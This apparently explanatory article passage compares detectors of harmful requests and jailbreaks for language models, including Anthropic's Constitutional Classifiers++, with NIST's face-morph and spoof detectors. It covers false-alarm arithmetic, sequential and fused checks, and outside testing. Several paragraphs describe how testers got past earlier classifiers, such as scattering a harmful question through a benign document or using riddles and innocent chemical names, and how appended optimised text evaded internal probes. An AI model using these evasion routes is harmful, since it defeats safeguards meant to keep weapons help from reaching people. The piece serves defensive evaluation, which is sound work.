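With Llama-3.1-8B, this improved detection of requests about biological weapons at low false alarm rates. AUROC calculated only over false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for an earlier Anthropic probe and 0.82 for a fine-tuned language model.

The eight stretches aren't independent evidence, though, because stretches overlap. Each starts one token after the previous one, so a single word appears in up to 16 stretches, and a word with a high enough score could appear in all eight. This may be one reason keywords remained a problem. On the innocent prompts with alarming words, SC-TopK's AUROC was only 0.015 higher than the earlier probe's with Llama and 0.027 higher with Qwen. Most of the probes, including SC-TopK, also flagged people asking for help with *Plague Inc.*,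 a game about spreading a disease.

He and colleagues didn't test SC-TopK on matched pairs. Their training data included some harmful and harmless requests on related topics, but most of the harmless test prompts came from separate sources, such as science exams and ordinary chats. *When Benchmarks Lie* doesn't test its remedies on matched pairs either, so Schwarz's repairs are the only ones tested on them.

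Even a perfect reading of a request wouldn't always show whether it is harmful. Someone who asks how a virus got into "our company's computers" may not work for the company. Neither the text nor the hidden states can establish whether they do, so Schwarz suggests that operators use verified information about the user's identity and permissions.

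## How many false alarms would such detectors raise, and do internal and output checks work better together?

Most chatbot users aren't attackers, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every input correctly.

### A million travellers

Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother say their frequency is hard to estimate without detection software, and that the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration checks. Suppose, for illustration, that one traveller in 10,000 has a morph in their passport, and that an airport screens a million travellers with a differential detector. The detector catches 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, roughly what NIST reports for a leading detector.

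The million includes 100 people with morphs, and the detector catches 72 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest travellers, which is 9,999 people. Only about one alarm in 140 is right. In general, for a morph frequency p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency:

| Assumed frequency of morphs | Morphs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
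|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

Catching more morphs barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If one image in 10,000 is a morph, even a detector that caught every morph would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more, but for half the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, roughly one-fortieth of the 0.3% at which NIST lists its results.

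Alarms that are mostly wrong can still be worth checking. If an officer needed ten minutes for each one, the 10,071 alarms would take about 1,680 hours, or 23 hours for each morph caught. A government might think that worthwhile, although the checks would still delay honest travellers. Conversely, NIST said in 2020 that even a detector that missed many morphs would be better than none if it raised almost no false alarms.

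### A million chatbot exchanges

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If we again assume that one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. Even if the system caught all of them, 400 of its 500 alarms would be false. Anthropic's first published system refused 0.38% of traffic, so under the same assumption at least 3,700 of its 3,800 alarms per million requests would have been false.

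No officer has to investigate these alarms, so they burden the users who don't get an answer, and they affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a text classifier did. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested text classifiers for prompt injections on harmless security prompts from public collections. One classifier had an F1 score above 98% on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of these prompts. They chose difficult prompts, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate of false alarms in normal use, but it suggests that a security engineer's harmless requests might often be flagged.

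False alarms also add up when a model works as an agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that a detector screening every tool result will process far more clean results than poisoned ones, and counts how many tasks contain at least one alarm. If a task involves 20 clean tool results, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

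### A 5% false alarm rate that turns into 27%

The arithmetic so far assumes that the false alarm rate stays where the operator set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four open models, using four detectors that read a model's internals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written to order, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which follows how a prompt's hidden states change from layer to layer, flagged 12% to 27% of these prompts, depending on the model. A check that used only the prompt's text had the same problem, so this isn't unique to detectors that read hidden states.

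Setting the thresholds on real prompts mostly fixed the false alarm problem, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best combination of detector and model caught an average of 42% of attacks across twelve kinds of jailbreak. Another combination caught only 17%, despite an average AUROC of 0.96.

A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama-2, the layer-by-layer detector caught 11% of one kind of jailbreak at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The jailbreaks had very similar scores, just below the first threshold. An operator who tested only at the higher false alarm rate would have thought the detector reliably caught this attack.

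### Checks in sequence

One remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the airport adds a check that catches 90% of morphs and has a 10% false alarm rate, which would be hopeless as a detector for all million travellers. It now sees only the 10,071 people who were already flagged:

| | Morphs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
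| Both checks, with unrelated mistakes | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| Both checks, with the same mistakes | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

In the last row, both checks flag the same honest travellers, perhaps because both react to poor lighting. They also catch the same morphs, so adding the second check changes nothing.

For a chatbot, the main advantage of running the checks in sequence is lower cost, as with Kramár and colleagues' combination for Gemini. If a flag from the probe only sends the prompt to a language model, the operator can set the probe's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. The threshold has to be low because the language model checks only the prompts that the probe flags.

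### Adding up the scores

The other remedy is fusion, which combines the scores of several checks before applying a threshold. Suppose genuine inputs have an average score of 0 and attacks an average of 3, both in bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1. One check then catches 75% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Averaging it with an equally good second check leaves the gap between the two groups at 3 but shrinks the standard deviation to

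√((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' errors:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 0.71 | 97% |

Fusing the checks' scores therefore depends on the checks making different mistakes, just as running them in sequence does. Fusion can also catch an attack that one check scores low, provided that every check runs on the input.

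Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tried the simplest version on spoofs. They added up the scores of four of the best detectors in a NIST test, using one group of four for impersonation (posing as someone else) and another for evasion (hiding one's own identity). These are some of the miss rates at a 1% false alarm rate:

| Type of spoof | Best single detector | Four detectors combined |
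|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Impersonation, undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 10% |
| Impersonation, close-up of a print or screen | 0.5% | 0% |
| Evasion, undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 26% |
| Evasion, undisclosed type 5 | 0% | 4% |

The combination ranked first or tied for first for all six types of impersonation and eight of the ten types of evasion. In the last row, one of the four detectors caught every spoof of that type on its own, but adding the scores of the three less accurate ones made the result worse. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because NIST chose the detectors after seeing how they did on the same images.

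These detectors all examine the image, so their success doesn't show that internal and output checks complement each other. Tehabsim and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence for language models, although they compared internal checks with a check on the input text, which measured perplexity, or how hard the prompt's words are to predict. The perplexity check performed poorly overall, catching 12–17% of attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral at a 1% false alarm rate. But on all three models it caught every jailbreak from SAA, the method that appends text tuned by an algorithm, while the four internal detectors caught almost none of these. An operator could flag a prompt if either kind of check did, and the false alarm rate would be at most the sum of their separate rates. Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test such a combination.

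### Anthropic's combined system

Constitutional Classifiers++ combines a probe on hidden states with a classifier that reads the reply. Anthropic's previous system used one text classifier for prompts and another for replies, and testers found two ways around it. They could scatter a harmful question through a harmless document, such as a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble the question. Or they could have the model write in riddles or call chemicals by innocent names, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

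Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the two together. To reduce this, they first put a smaller text classifier in front of it, then replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe.

The probe reads the hidden states from all of Claude's layers at every token and smooths its score over time, so that one alarming word isn't enough. Training it raised a difficulty, because the labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful. A harmful exchange may begin with many innocent sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the error at token t the weight

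w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the smoothed score at that token and the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange. If an exchange had just three scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights would be 0.2%, 5% and 95%. The probe can then give the innocent beginning a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

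In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examines the exchange as well. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The design therefore runs the checks in sequence to save computing and combines their scores to improve the final decision. Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) on for further checking, and the combined score flagged only about 500 of those.

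The company also paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

| System | Computing, relative to the old system | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
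| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction comes from newer models and better engineering, but moving from two text classifiers to a probe and one text classifier cut computation about eightfold.

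The false alarm rate didn't improve with that step. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two earlier text-only systems, although the figures come from different periods and the systems protected different models.

The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. At the rate for the two text classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Paid testers of the earlier system hadn't found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

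A separate experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of check complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, with every detector set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the classifier based on Haiku. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. Combining detectors helps more when their scores are less correlated, and the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

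It is still unclear why the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The probe read the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, so the benefit of combining them might come from using a different model rather than from reading a model's internal representations. Adding a text classifier made from Sonnet 4 would make the test fairer. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each pair on the test data, but this probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

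### What to do with a flagged photo

A border agency can use human reviewers as its second check. Ngan and Grother advised agencies in 2025 to set the threshold according to how many flagged photos their staff can review. A passport office with 10,000 applications a day and time to investigate 30 of them would need a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. An agency that enrols people remotely might choose a lower threshold and send anyone flagged to have a photo taken in person.

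Another suggestion is for gates to skip morph detection for citizens of countries that take passport photos under supervision, which makes morphs unlikely. This would raise the base rate of morphs among the travellers still checked, who would include nearly all the morphs but fewer of the people who might set off a false alarm.

When a differential detector flags someone at a gate, Ngan and Grother recommend a second inspection with a new, high-quality photo. Call the passport photo M, the gate photo X and the new photo Y. An honest traveller should usually produce match scores in this order:

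score(M, X) < score(M, Y) < score(X, Y)

The new photo is clearer than the gate photo, so it should match the passport photo better. The two photos taken that day should match each other best of all. If the new photo still matches the passport photo much less well than two photos of one person normally do, and the passport is recent, the passport photo may be a morph. This step should clear travellers whose only problem was a bad gate photo, which caused some of the false alarms in Scherhag and colleagues' tests. Officers can also look for missing scars or moles and differently shaped ears. If the passport stores fingerprints or an iris image, comparing those is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the face photo.

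A passport office that has only the submitted photo can examine the file's metadata. The metadata may name the morphing software, though a careful attacker would edit it. For a renewal, staff can also compare the photo with the applicant's earlier ones and search the database for other people who match. If staff still suspect the photo, Ngan and Grother advise refusing the application, keeping the evidence and asking for a photo from a trusted source.

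Mei Ngan said when NIST released the advice that preventing people from submitting morphs is more effective than any of these measures. If an official takes the photo, or a vetted photographer sends it directly to the agency, the applicant has no chance to submit a morph. An unattended photo booth can also prevent this if it protects the file from tampering and has a spoof detector, since someone could otherwise hold up a morph on a tablet to the camera.

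### Who checks the detectors?

Biometric detectors have an established system of outside testing. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test spoof detection and report the results, and ISO/IEC 20059 does the same for testing how well face recognition systems resist morphed images. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers, using images the developers never receive. Its 2023 spoof test covered 82 detectors from 45 developers, with about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. NIST didn't tell developers which attacks it would use. Afterwards it named only the attacks that several developers could detect, so that nobody could tune a product to the rest.

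The results varied widely. In NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, Ngan said that some developers' detectors caught two or three types of attack but none caught every type. The test covered only software that judges a finished picture or video. It left out infrared and depth cameras, systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head, and attackers who feed a fake video straight into the phone's software.

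Testing of jailbreak detectors is less developed. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells such systems, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On jailbreaks, general language models asked to judge the prompts usually caught more than specialised detectors and raised fewer false alarms, but they were slower and often far more expensive. On prompt injections, the two best specialised detectors did better than the general models.

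Waibl and colleagues could include only systems that an outside company can install or rent. This excludes Constitutional Classifiers++ and other detectors that developers run around their own models, even though those detectors are best placed to read hidden states. Waibl and colleagues share their test data with approved users, and Shire and Kim publish theirs. Sharing the data lets other researchers check the results, but it also lets developers train on the test data. NIST prevents this by keeping its test images hidden.

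Tehabsim and colleagues fill part of the gap by testing internal detectors they didn't invent, but only on open models and with published jailbreaks that weren't designed to evade those detectors. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI all tried to break various versions of Anthropic's system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but don't report their results separately. The 0.05% figure comes from Anthropic's private traffic, so outsiders can't check it.
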